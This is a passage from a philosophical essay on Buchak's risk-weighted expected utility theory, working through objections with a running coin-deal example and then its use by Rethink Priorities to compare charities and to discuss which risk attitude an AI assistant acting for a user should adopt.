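Resolute choice therefore avoids the loss, and Briggs doesn't dispute this. For sophisticated choice, Buchak challenges the first premise by denying that the better strategy is available. She argues that Jeff can't choose the whole plan of not paying and not swapping at any one moment, since his later self decides whether to swap. Briggs answers that a plan can be available even if it isn't available at any single time, because Jeff only has to take each step when it comes.

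Buchak responds by imagining two people in place of the earlier and later Jeff. Each does the best he can given what the other will do, but they end up with a result that both like less than another they could have reached. On the standard view in game theory, this is unfortunate, but neither person is irrational. If Jeff's earlier and later selves are related in this way, losing the 0.1 is also unfortunate but not irrational. If he is instead a single agent responsible for the whole sequence, he can be resolute.

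Briggs also reads Buchak as challenging the second premise, on the grounds that one can explain and defend the choices that lead to the loss. Buchak says she accepts the premise but denies that it's irrational to have preferences that call for sophisticated or resolute choice.

Buchak's reply is coherent, but it leaves Jeff in an awkward position. He must either be resolute and keep a deal he values at 1 when he could have one he now values at 1.5, just to follow a plan he made before he knew about the coins, or be sophisticated and pay to stop himself from doing what he will have good reason to do.

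Switching to another theory wouldn't help him if it still allowed all four of his choices. Once he hears that the coins match, the original pair and the stripped pair both offer a choice between one good for certain and an even chance of everything or nothing. He chose differently in the two pairs, so at least one of those choices must conflict with what he would do now, unless his preference depends on possibilities that are already ruled out. This objection applies only to the reversal. It doesn't affect his preference for the one-coin deal over the two-coin deal, which he still prefers by 1 to 0.5 after hearing that the coins match.

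### Prizes that are themselves gambles

Briggs adds that REU maximizers will find it hard to simplify decisions. An EU maximizer can work out what the prize deal is worth if the coins match and what it is worth if they don't, then average the two. If Jeff tries this, he gets 1.5 and 1. These combine to 1 + r(½) × 0.5 = 1.125, so he wrongly concludes that the prize deal beats the one-coin deal. Buchak replies that Jeff can still group states together as long as no outcome outside the group ranks between two outcomes inside it. He can separate TT from the rest, but he can't group HH with TT, because getting a single good ranks between getting everything and getting nothing.

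This restriction is a problem because nearly every outcome could itself turn out in different ways. The gloves may keep Jeff warm for ten winters, or he may leave them on a bus. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that REU theory applies only when the outcomes include everything the agent cares about, and that no outcome specified in that much detail is guaranteed. Even receiving $1 million for certain is a gamble, because the rest of one's life could still go in many ways.

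Thoma and Weisberg test this on Allais's lotteries, replacing each sum of money with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on 0 for no money, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², the "safe" million then scores 0.887, while the lottery that risks it for a chance of $5 million scores 0.900, so the agent no longer makes the choice that REU theory was supposed to explain. Raising the exponent in r makes her more cautious, but she then loses the other half of the Allais pattern before she regains this one. A standard deviation of 0.1 allows the pattern, with exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9, but then a million dollars outweighs ten standard deviations of ordinary luck, which Thoma and Weisberg find incredible.

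Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, objects to the bell curves. She argues that money mainly protects people from the worst outcomes, so the curve for $1 million should have a high centre and a long tail of unlikely misfortunes, while the curve for no money should have a long tail of unlikely successes. With such curves, and if $5 million is only 1.3 times as good as $1 million, r(p) = p² gives the usual choices at standard deviations of up to 0.17. She admits that these figures are speculative. She also replies that people who answer Allais's questions take the prizes at face value, as they are supposed to in a thought experiment. If the prizes are really gambles, she says, these people are misapplying sound reasoning, which REU theory still captures.

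That protects the theory as an account of the thought experiment, but it is less help to someone facing an actual choice. A little uncertainty about the rest of Jeff's day is enough to remove the reversal. Suppose unrelated luck will raise or lower his utility by 0.5, with equal probability, whichever deal he takes. The one-coin deal now scores 0.75 and the prize deal 0.78, so he takes the prize deal in the first pair as well as the second, as an EU maximizer would.

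Jeff's original preference is much more robust. The two-coin deal has the same average as the one-coin deal but is more spread out, and it remains so when the same independent luck is added to both. Anyone with a strictly convex r prefers the less spread-out of two such gambles. With the extra gain or loss of 0.5, Jeff still favours the one-coin deal, by 0.75 to 0.53.

### The long run

Most people face many future gambles, which are another source of background luck. Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* that if rational agents evaluate whole courses of action over time, REU theory makes approximately the same recommendations as EU theory. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over a long series of gambles, so a plan of always taking the one with the higher average becomes nearly safe.

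Two choices are enough to change Jeff's preference. Suppose he will face the choice between the one-coin deal and the prize deal twice, with fresh coins, and that the utilities add up. Taking the one-coin deal both times is worth 2. Taking the prize deal both times has an REU of 2.23, because he would leave with nothing only one time in sixteen. A resolute Jeff therefore takes the prize deal from the start. He could avoid this by considering each choice in isolation, but Thoma argues that being more permissive about planning or framing undermines the claim that r describes a steady disposition towards risk. Resolute choice therefore has a serious drawback as an answer to Briggs.

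Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves that if one gamble has a strictly higher average than another, an REU maximizer with a continuous r will prefer repeating the first to repeating the second, given enough repetitions. A similar result holds for a single choice followed by enough other risky choices, and agents who choose sophisticatedly are also affected. The number of repetitions needed depends heavily on r. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people. An agent with r(p) = p² prefers the gamble after 11 repetitions, one with p⁴ after 55, and one with p⁵ only after well over 1,000. Wilkinson also shows that for any fixed number of future choices, some decisions have stakes so high that REU theory still recommends caution. People also make some of their most important decisions only once, or near the end of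 their lives.

Gambles with equal averages are another exception. Jeff's original deals have equal averages if the stamp and the gloves are independent goods, so he will prefer the one-coin deal however often he repeats the choice. But if the two-coin deal came with a bonus worth only 0.01, a resolute Jeff would switch to it after about 1,600 repetitions.

Wilkinson's high-stakes cases show that REU theory is a real alternative to EU theory, but they give little support to the everyday caution that Jeff was meant to illustrate. If Jeff expects a lifetime of small gambles and plans for them together, he has little reason to give up much for the certainty of a pair of gloves.

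### Flipping a coin to break a tie

If the prize were worth 6 instead of 4, the one-coin deal and the prize deal would both have an REU of 1, so Jeff would be indifferent between them. If he flipped a third coin to decide, he would have a one-in-eight chance of nothing, a three-in-four chance of a single good and a one-in-eight chance of everything. The REU of the flip is (⅞)² + 7 × (⅛)² = 0.875, which is less than 1, so according to REU theory he shouldn't use a coin to choose between two deals that he likes equally.

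Doody (2023) shows in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking* that whenever r is strictly convex and the agent is indifferent between, say, a gamble and a sure thing, she prefers either one to a coin flip between them. The flip's probability of yielding at least a given payoff is the average of the two options' probabilities, and a strictly convex r gives the average of two different probabilities less weight than the average of their separate weights. This preference is hard to defend as caution. In Doody's example, a bet on a horse and a bet against it each have an REU of 2.125, and a coin flip between them has an REU of about 2.03. All three have the same mean and variance, so the flip adds no risk by the common measure of variance.

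Jeff could pick a deal without flipping a coin, but if he has no idea beforehand which one he will pick, his own future choice is like a coin flip to him. Suppose one door leads to a table with both deals on it, and another leads to a certain 0.9. If he expects to pick at random, the first door is worth 0.875 to him, so he takes the second, although he would prefer either deal to the 0.9. Doody also shows that the order in which an REU maximizer considers her options can determine her choice. Given three equally good prizes, she may keep whichever one she considers first, because rejecting it would leave her with a toss-up between the other two.

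Resolute choice would also solve this problem, because Jeff could settle on one of the deals in advance. Doody, citing Thoma's argument, calls this solution a "Pyrrhic victory" because a resolute REU maximizer ends up behaving much like an EU maximizer.

### Weighting outcomes by how good they are

Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, take the tie-breaking problem as a reason to replace REU theory. They defend an axiom called betweenness, which requires an agent who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent to randomizing over them. Their alternative, weighted-linear utility, gives each outcome a weight w that depends on how good the outcome is, whatever its rank in the gamble. The value of a gamble is the weighted average

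WLU = [p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)]

A cautious agent gives worse outcomes more weight. If every outcome has the same weight, the formula reduces to EU.

Betweenness follows from the formula. If two gambles have the same value, a coin flip between them averages their numerators and their denominators, and the ratio stays the same. Since every gamble gets a single number, preferences are also complete and transitive. They also respect stochastic dominance if the weights don't fall too quickly as outcomes improve. The theory violates the sure-thing principle, but so does any theory that permits Jeff's four choices.

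It also yields Jeff's original choice. With the stamp and the gloves worth 1 each, the one-coin deal is worth 1, and the two-coin deal is worth less whenever w(both) is smaller than w(nothing). For example, weights of 1 for nothing, 0.4 for one good and 0.3 for both make the two-coin deal worth 0.67. If the stamp, the gloves and the original prize of 4 together get a weight of 0.18, Jeff makes the other choices as well. He prefers the one-coin deal, worth 1, to the prize deal, worth 0.95, and the stripped prize deal, worth 0.34, to the stripped one-coin deal, worth 0.29.

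Bottomley and Williamson add that neither EU theory nor REU theory allows an agent's attitude to risk to depend on the stakes. If all of Jeff's utilities were multiplied by ten, the EU and REU of each option would be too, so he would make the same choices. Weighted-linear utility theory does allow this dependence, so Jeff could gamble freely for stamps and be careful with his savings.

The problem of learning whether the coins match still arises, but in the other pair. With these weights, Jeff would keep the one-coin deal if he learned that the coins match, because the prize deal would then be worth only 0.92. But in the stripped pair he initially prefers the prize deal, and the same news would make him want to swap it for the one-coin deal. He would pay a little to prevent that, and end up with less in every state than if he had kept the prize deal.

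## Buchak's theory in Rethink Priorities' work on risk aversion

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, has used Buchak's formula to compare charities. Its *Causes and uncertainty* introduces a 2023 series of reports on donors who don't simply maximize expected value, here the average amount of good an action would do for everyone it affects. The series works out what people should do if they hold other attitudes to risk. One outside response, *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, notes that the series didn't set out to argue against expected value.

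### Three kinds of risk aversion

In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, Clatterbuck distinguishes three attitudes that people call risk aversion. Some people want above all to avoid the worst outcomes, and Buchak's theory describes them. Others dislike the chance that their own action will achieve nothing or do harm, which is difference-making risk aversion. Others are averse to ambiguity, which means they dislike acting on probabilities they don't know.

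Clatterbuck illustrates ambiguity aversion with Matt and Pat, who both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Matt has watched it land heads about half the time in 1,000 flips, while Pat knows nothing about the coin. Each can take $1 for certain or a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails. If both are averse to ambiguity but otherwise neutral about risk, Matt will take the bet, and Pat may prefer the dollar.

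Jeff knows that his coins are fair, so ambiguity aversion can't explain his choice. REU theory explains it as avoiding the worst outcome. But his stated reason, that he wants to be sure of getting something, fits difference-making risk aversion equally well. If he turned down both deals, he would have nothing however the coins landed, so what a deal adds is the same as what he ends up with. The two attitudes can lead to different choices only when what he would have without a deal depends on the coins.

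### Shrimp and people

Clatterbuck compares two actions of similar cost, using invented figures. One raises the welfare of 100 million farmed shrimp from −0.01 each to 0, and the other raises the welfare of 1,000 people from 10 each to 50. Clatterbuck sets the chance that shrimp are sentient (able to feel pleasure and pain) at 0.1. If they aren't, their lives add nothing to total welfare under either action.

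| | Shrimp are sentient (0.1) | Shrimp aren't sentient (0.9) | Expected value | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −990,000 | 10,000 | −90,000 | −180,000 |
| Help humans | −950,000 | 50,000 | −50,000 | −140,000 |
| Help shrimp | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The REU of doing nothing is −990,000 + 0.9² × 1,000,000 = −180,000. Squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, so the state in which shrimp suffer gets a weight of 0.19 instead of 0.1. Helping shrimp leaves the world equally good in both states, so its score doesn't change, and its lead over helping humans grows from 60,000 to 150,000. An expected value maximizer would help the shrimp if the chance that they are sentient were above 0.04, while an REU maximizer with this risk function would help them if it were above about 0.02.

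Helping shrimp is the only option that rules out the terrible outcome, which is why a theory of caution can favor it despite its 90% chance of achieving nothing. It works like insurance, which usually pays nothing but is valuable because it pays when things are bad.

McAuliffe's *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) gives an example closer to Jeff's original choice, because its two options have the same average. Farmers could switch to a pesticide that kills insects less painfully, or stop using pesticide, which would spare insects a painful death but double their number. There is a 0.2 chance that the insects' lives are miserable and a 0.8 chance that they are neutral. If they are miserable, the total is −6,000 with the humane pesticide and −10,000 with none. If they are neutral, the totals are −1,000 and 0. Both options average −2,000. With r(p) = p², the humane pesticide scores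 −2,800 and ending pesticide use scores −3,600, so an REU maximizer chooses the pesticide, just as Jeff chooses the less spread-out deal. McAuliffe gives −10,000 as the score for ending pesticide use, but that omits the 0.8 chance of a better outcome. The error doesn't change which option scores highest, but it makes ending pesticide use look much worse than keeping the present, more painful pesticide, which scores −3,800, when it is slightly better.

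### Making a difference

To model difference-making risk aversion, Clatterbuck keeps Buchak's formula but first subtracts the value of what would have happened if the donor had done nothing. Helping humans then adds 40,000 for certain. Helping shrimp adds 1,000,000 if they are sentient and nothing if they aren't, so squaring the probability gives it a score of 0.1² × 1,000,000 = 10,000. The donor now helps the humans, whereas she would help the shrimp if she were avoiding the worst outcomes.

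The reversal depends on the low probability that shrimp are sentient. With these figures, the two actions tie at a probability of 0.2, and Clatterbuck notes that Rethink Priorities' own rough estimate averages about 0.43. This attitude to risk also doesn't always favour people over animals. Clatterbuck adds a campaign that would raise the welfare of a million chickens from −1 to 1, with a 0.9 chance that chickens are sentient. The same formula gives it a score of 1.62 million. Clatterbuck's table lists half that, but the chicken campaign ranks first by a wide margin on either figure.

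A donor who is afraid of achieving nothing can also spread her money across several causes. Clatterbuck describes Shane, who assigns a 0.1 probability of sentience to each of shrimp, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms. If these probabilities are independent, the probability that at least one of the five is sentient is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If sentience evolved once in a shared ancestor, so that either all five have it or none do, that probability is still 0.1. Like Jeff, Shane has to care about how his prospects are correlated as well as how likely each one is.

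The philosopher Hilary Greaves and colleagues showed in 2022 that difference-making risk aversion can lead people to choose stochastically dominated options. Jeff's deals can be adapted to show how. Suppose a friend will give him a scarf if both coins land tails, whichever deal he takes, and that the stamp, the gloves and the scarf are independent goods worth 1 each.

| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
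| What Jeff has after the one-coin deal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| What Jeff has after the two-coin deal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What the one-coin deal adds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What the two-coin deal adds | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Either deal now leaves Jeff with a three-in-four chance of one good and a one-in-four chance of two. If he cares about what he ends up with, he is indifferent between them, and adding a penny to HH in the two-coin deal would make him take it, since it would then stochastically dominate the other. But if he cares about what the deal itself adds, he is still choosing between a guarantee and a gamble. He values them at 1 and about 0.625, so he takes the guarantee even though the two-coin deal with the penny dominates it.

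Greaves and colleagues conclude that someone with this attitude cares about causing good things, not only about good things happening. Causing them might make her life more meaningful, but this is a concern about herself. Clatterbuck replies that people can have the same worry about someone else's action. In one example, Jane, a major philanthropist, moves millions of dollars from child malnutrition to insect farms because she thinks there is a 1% chance that the insects are sentient. Someone with no part in the decision might object that the money will almost certainly do nothing. Clatterbuck suggests imagining 1,000 possible futures. An expected value maximizer is satisfied if the action improves just one of them by enough. Someone else might think that the number of futures it improves matters in itself.

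This answers the charge of self-regard but not the problem of dominance. An onlooker who wanted Jeff's deal to make a difference would also pick the one-coin deal in the scarf case, although it gives Jeff a worse spread of outcomes. A more modest defence is that donors usually know far more about what their gift will do than about how much good the world will contain, so considering only the gift's effects may be a useful shortcut. That shortcut would need a safeguard for cases like the scarf. Jeff's original choice can't support a stronger defence, because it doesn't distinguish between the two attitudes.

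### Comparing charitable projects

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report by Laura Duffy, applies these models to seven kinds of project. Two concern human health: the Against Malaria Foundation and campaigns for road safety laws in developing countries. Three concern animals: campaigns to get hens out of cages, stunning shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp farms' water. The other two, a conservative project and a riskier one with a higher expected value, aim to prevent an existential catastrophe, which would destroy most of the value of the future.

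For REU, Duffy ranks eight possible states of the world that differ in whether hens are suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether a catastrophe cuts off the future. For the difference-making version, which she developed with Clatterbuck, she ranks the changes each project might bring about. She also tests weighted-linear utility and several forms of ambiguity aversion.

The hen campaigns do well under almost every model, averting over ten times as much suffering as the Against Malaria Foundation for the same money. The results for existential risk projects vary much more. If the effects of preventing a catastrophe last 10,000 to 100,000 years, these projects are between five and a hundred times as cost-effective as the next best under both expected value and REU. If the effects last only 100 to 1,000 years, these projects are about as cost-effective as the hen campaigns. Under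 the difference-making version, even slight risk aversion makes the risky project worse than doing nothing, and moderate risk aversion makes the conservative one worse than doing nothing too.

To illustrate how much caution this takes, Duffy imagines a donor who must choose between saving 10 people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. An expected value maximizer would gamble if the chance were above 1%. A donor who insists on at least 3% would, in the difference-making model, reject all the existential risk projects. A donor with the risk function r(p) = p² is considerably more cautious and requires a chance of 10%.

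So Buchak's own theory, applied to the state of the world, gives donors little reason to avoid these long shots. The difference-making version gives them a strong reason to, but it can also recommend dominated options. Duffy's models of ambiguity aversion count against the risky project too, with or without REU, because the project's chances of helping or backfiring are so uncertain.

Duffy calls the models works in progress and says they can't settle which charity is most cost-effective. Their results depend on assumptions, some of which are little more than guesses, including how many years of benefit to credit to a project that prevents a catastrophe. The difference-making version also assumes that such a project achieves something only if it stops a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. A donor who considers lowering the probability an achievement in itself would need another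 model, which Duffy provides. In that model, the conservative project can remain worthwhile if it is likely to have an effect and unlikely to backfire.

### Gambling with other people's goods

Unlike Jeff, donors choose for others, and it isn't obvious that the same caution is reasonable for them. Buchak (2023) argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that avoiding risk can be a good reason for donors to divide their money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one, and that ambiguity aversion can be another.

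For example, suppose two charities each have an independent 50% chance of success. If they succeed, a donor's whole budget would do 12 units of good at the first or 10 at the second, and half the budget would do half as much. Giving everything to the first has an expected value of 6, and splitting the budget equally has an expected value of 5.5. With r(p) = p², giving everything to the first scores 3 and splitting scores 3.375. Splitting scores higher because it reduces the chance of achieving nothing from ½ to ¼.

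But these scores count only what the donor's own gift achieves. If she cares about the total amount of good in the world, her gift adds a small gamble to an enormous one. Unrelated luck was enough to remove Jeff's reversal in the prize case, and there is much more of it here. An REU maximizer with a smooth risk function will therefore treat the gift almost as an expected value maximizer would, unless it pays off mainly when the world is going badly or mainly when it is going well. In the shrimp example, REU makes a large difference only because the help does good in the state that is already worst.

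Jeff also differs from a donor in that both prizes go to him. Suppose instead that the stamp is for Ann and the gloves are for Ben. Each has an even chance of a prize under either deal, so neither has any reason to prefer the one-coin deal, however cautious they are. If the donor prefers it, her reason can't be respect for their attitudes to risk, so she must think it matters in itself that somebody gets something. That isn't absurd, but she could just as well prefer the two-coin deal because it treats Ann and Ben alike half the time, while the one-coin deal always leaves one of them out. Jeff's case gives no guidance on which of these preferences she should have.

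Buchak has also proposed that someone who acts for several people, or for a person whose attitude to risk she doesn't know, should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable (as summarized in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024). This rule has some appeal when a doctor treats an unconscious patient. It is much harder to apply to the distant future, because what people do now affects how many people will ever live. Nobody has found a way of adding up different people's interests that works when the population can vary and also respects attitudes to risk when the population is fixed. Without one, the ideal of respecting people's caution may give no guidance on existential risk.

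### Whose attitude to risk?

Clatterbuck and colleagues ask a related question about AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. In their example, Nate and Kate are each choosing where to go for dinner. Both think a fashionable new restaurant is more than twice as good as a mediocre one that takes reservations, and both give themselves a 50% chance of getting a table at the new one. Nate goes to the new restaurant and Kate books the mediocre one. If missing out is worth 0 and Kate's risk function is r(p) = p², she prefers the mediocre restaurant as long as the new one is less than four times as good. Her tastes and the odds therefore aren't enough for an AI assistant to work out which restaurant to choose for her.

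The assistant could copy its user's attitude to risk, or developers could offer a menu of assistants with different attitudes and rule out reckless ones. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the menu because different methods of measuring people's attitudes give inconsistent results and because developers share responsibility for what their systems do.

They also think the answer depends on why attitudes to risk matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. The client has lost something she values if she cares about the risk itself, but not if her caution is only a means to getting money, as on Buchak's view. Clatterbuck and colleagues infer that Buchak's view fits better with letting the adviser, or the AI, use a different attitude to risk from the client's. This inference seems too quick, because Jeff could object to an assistant picking the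 two-coin deal for him even if he didn't value safety for its own sake. Before the coins land, the assistant would be choosing what he considers a worse way to get what he wants.

Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities wrote in the 2023 series that the organisation would keep calculating expected value for its own decisions, but would also use REU and weighted-linear utility and look for options that do well under all three, rather than endorse a single attitude to risk. They think each theory gives up some plausible principle, and that no argument for one over the others is decisive. They add that REU is still partly open to the complaint that expected value theory favours tiny chances of enormous gains, since a large enough gain can outweigh even a squared probability.

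On 20 May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that divides donations between global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Its model estimates each recipient's impact under eight risk profiles. Rethink Priorities describes these as ranging from risk-neutral expected value, through discounting optimistic scenarios, to giving significant extra weight to avoiding harms. Each of 14 worldviews combines an approach to risk with moral and empirical assumptions. The recommended split depends on how much credence the fund's researchers give each worldview. Donors who disagree can enter their own views in an online tool, Donor Compass, and get a different split.

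Letting donors choose a risk profile fits Buchak's view that reasonable people can differ about risk. Assigning credences to worldviews that include a risk profile is harder to reconcile with her view, because a credence is a degree of belief that something is true, and on her account Jeff's risk function isn't true or false. A donor can still be unsure how much caution is appropriate when the gains and losses fall on other people, but that is a moral question that Jeff doesn't face when he chooses between his two deals.
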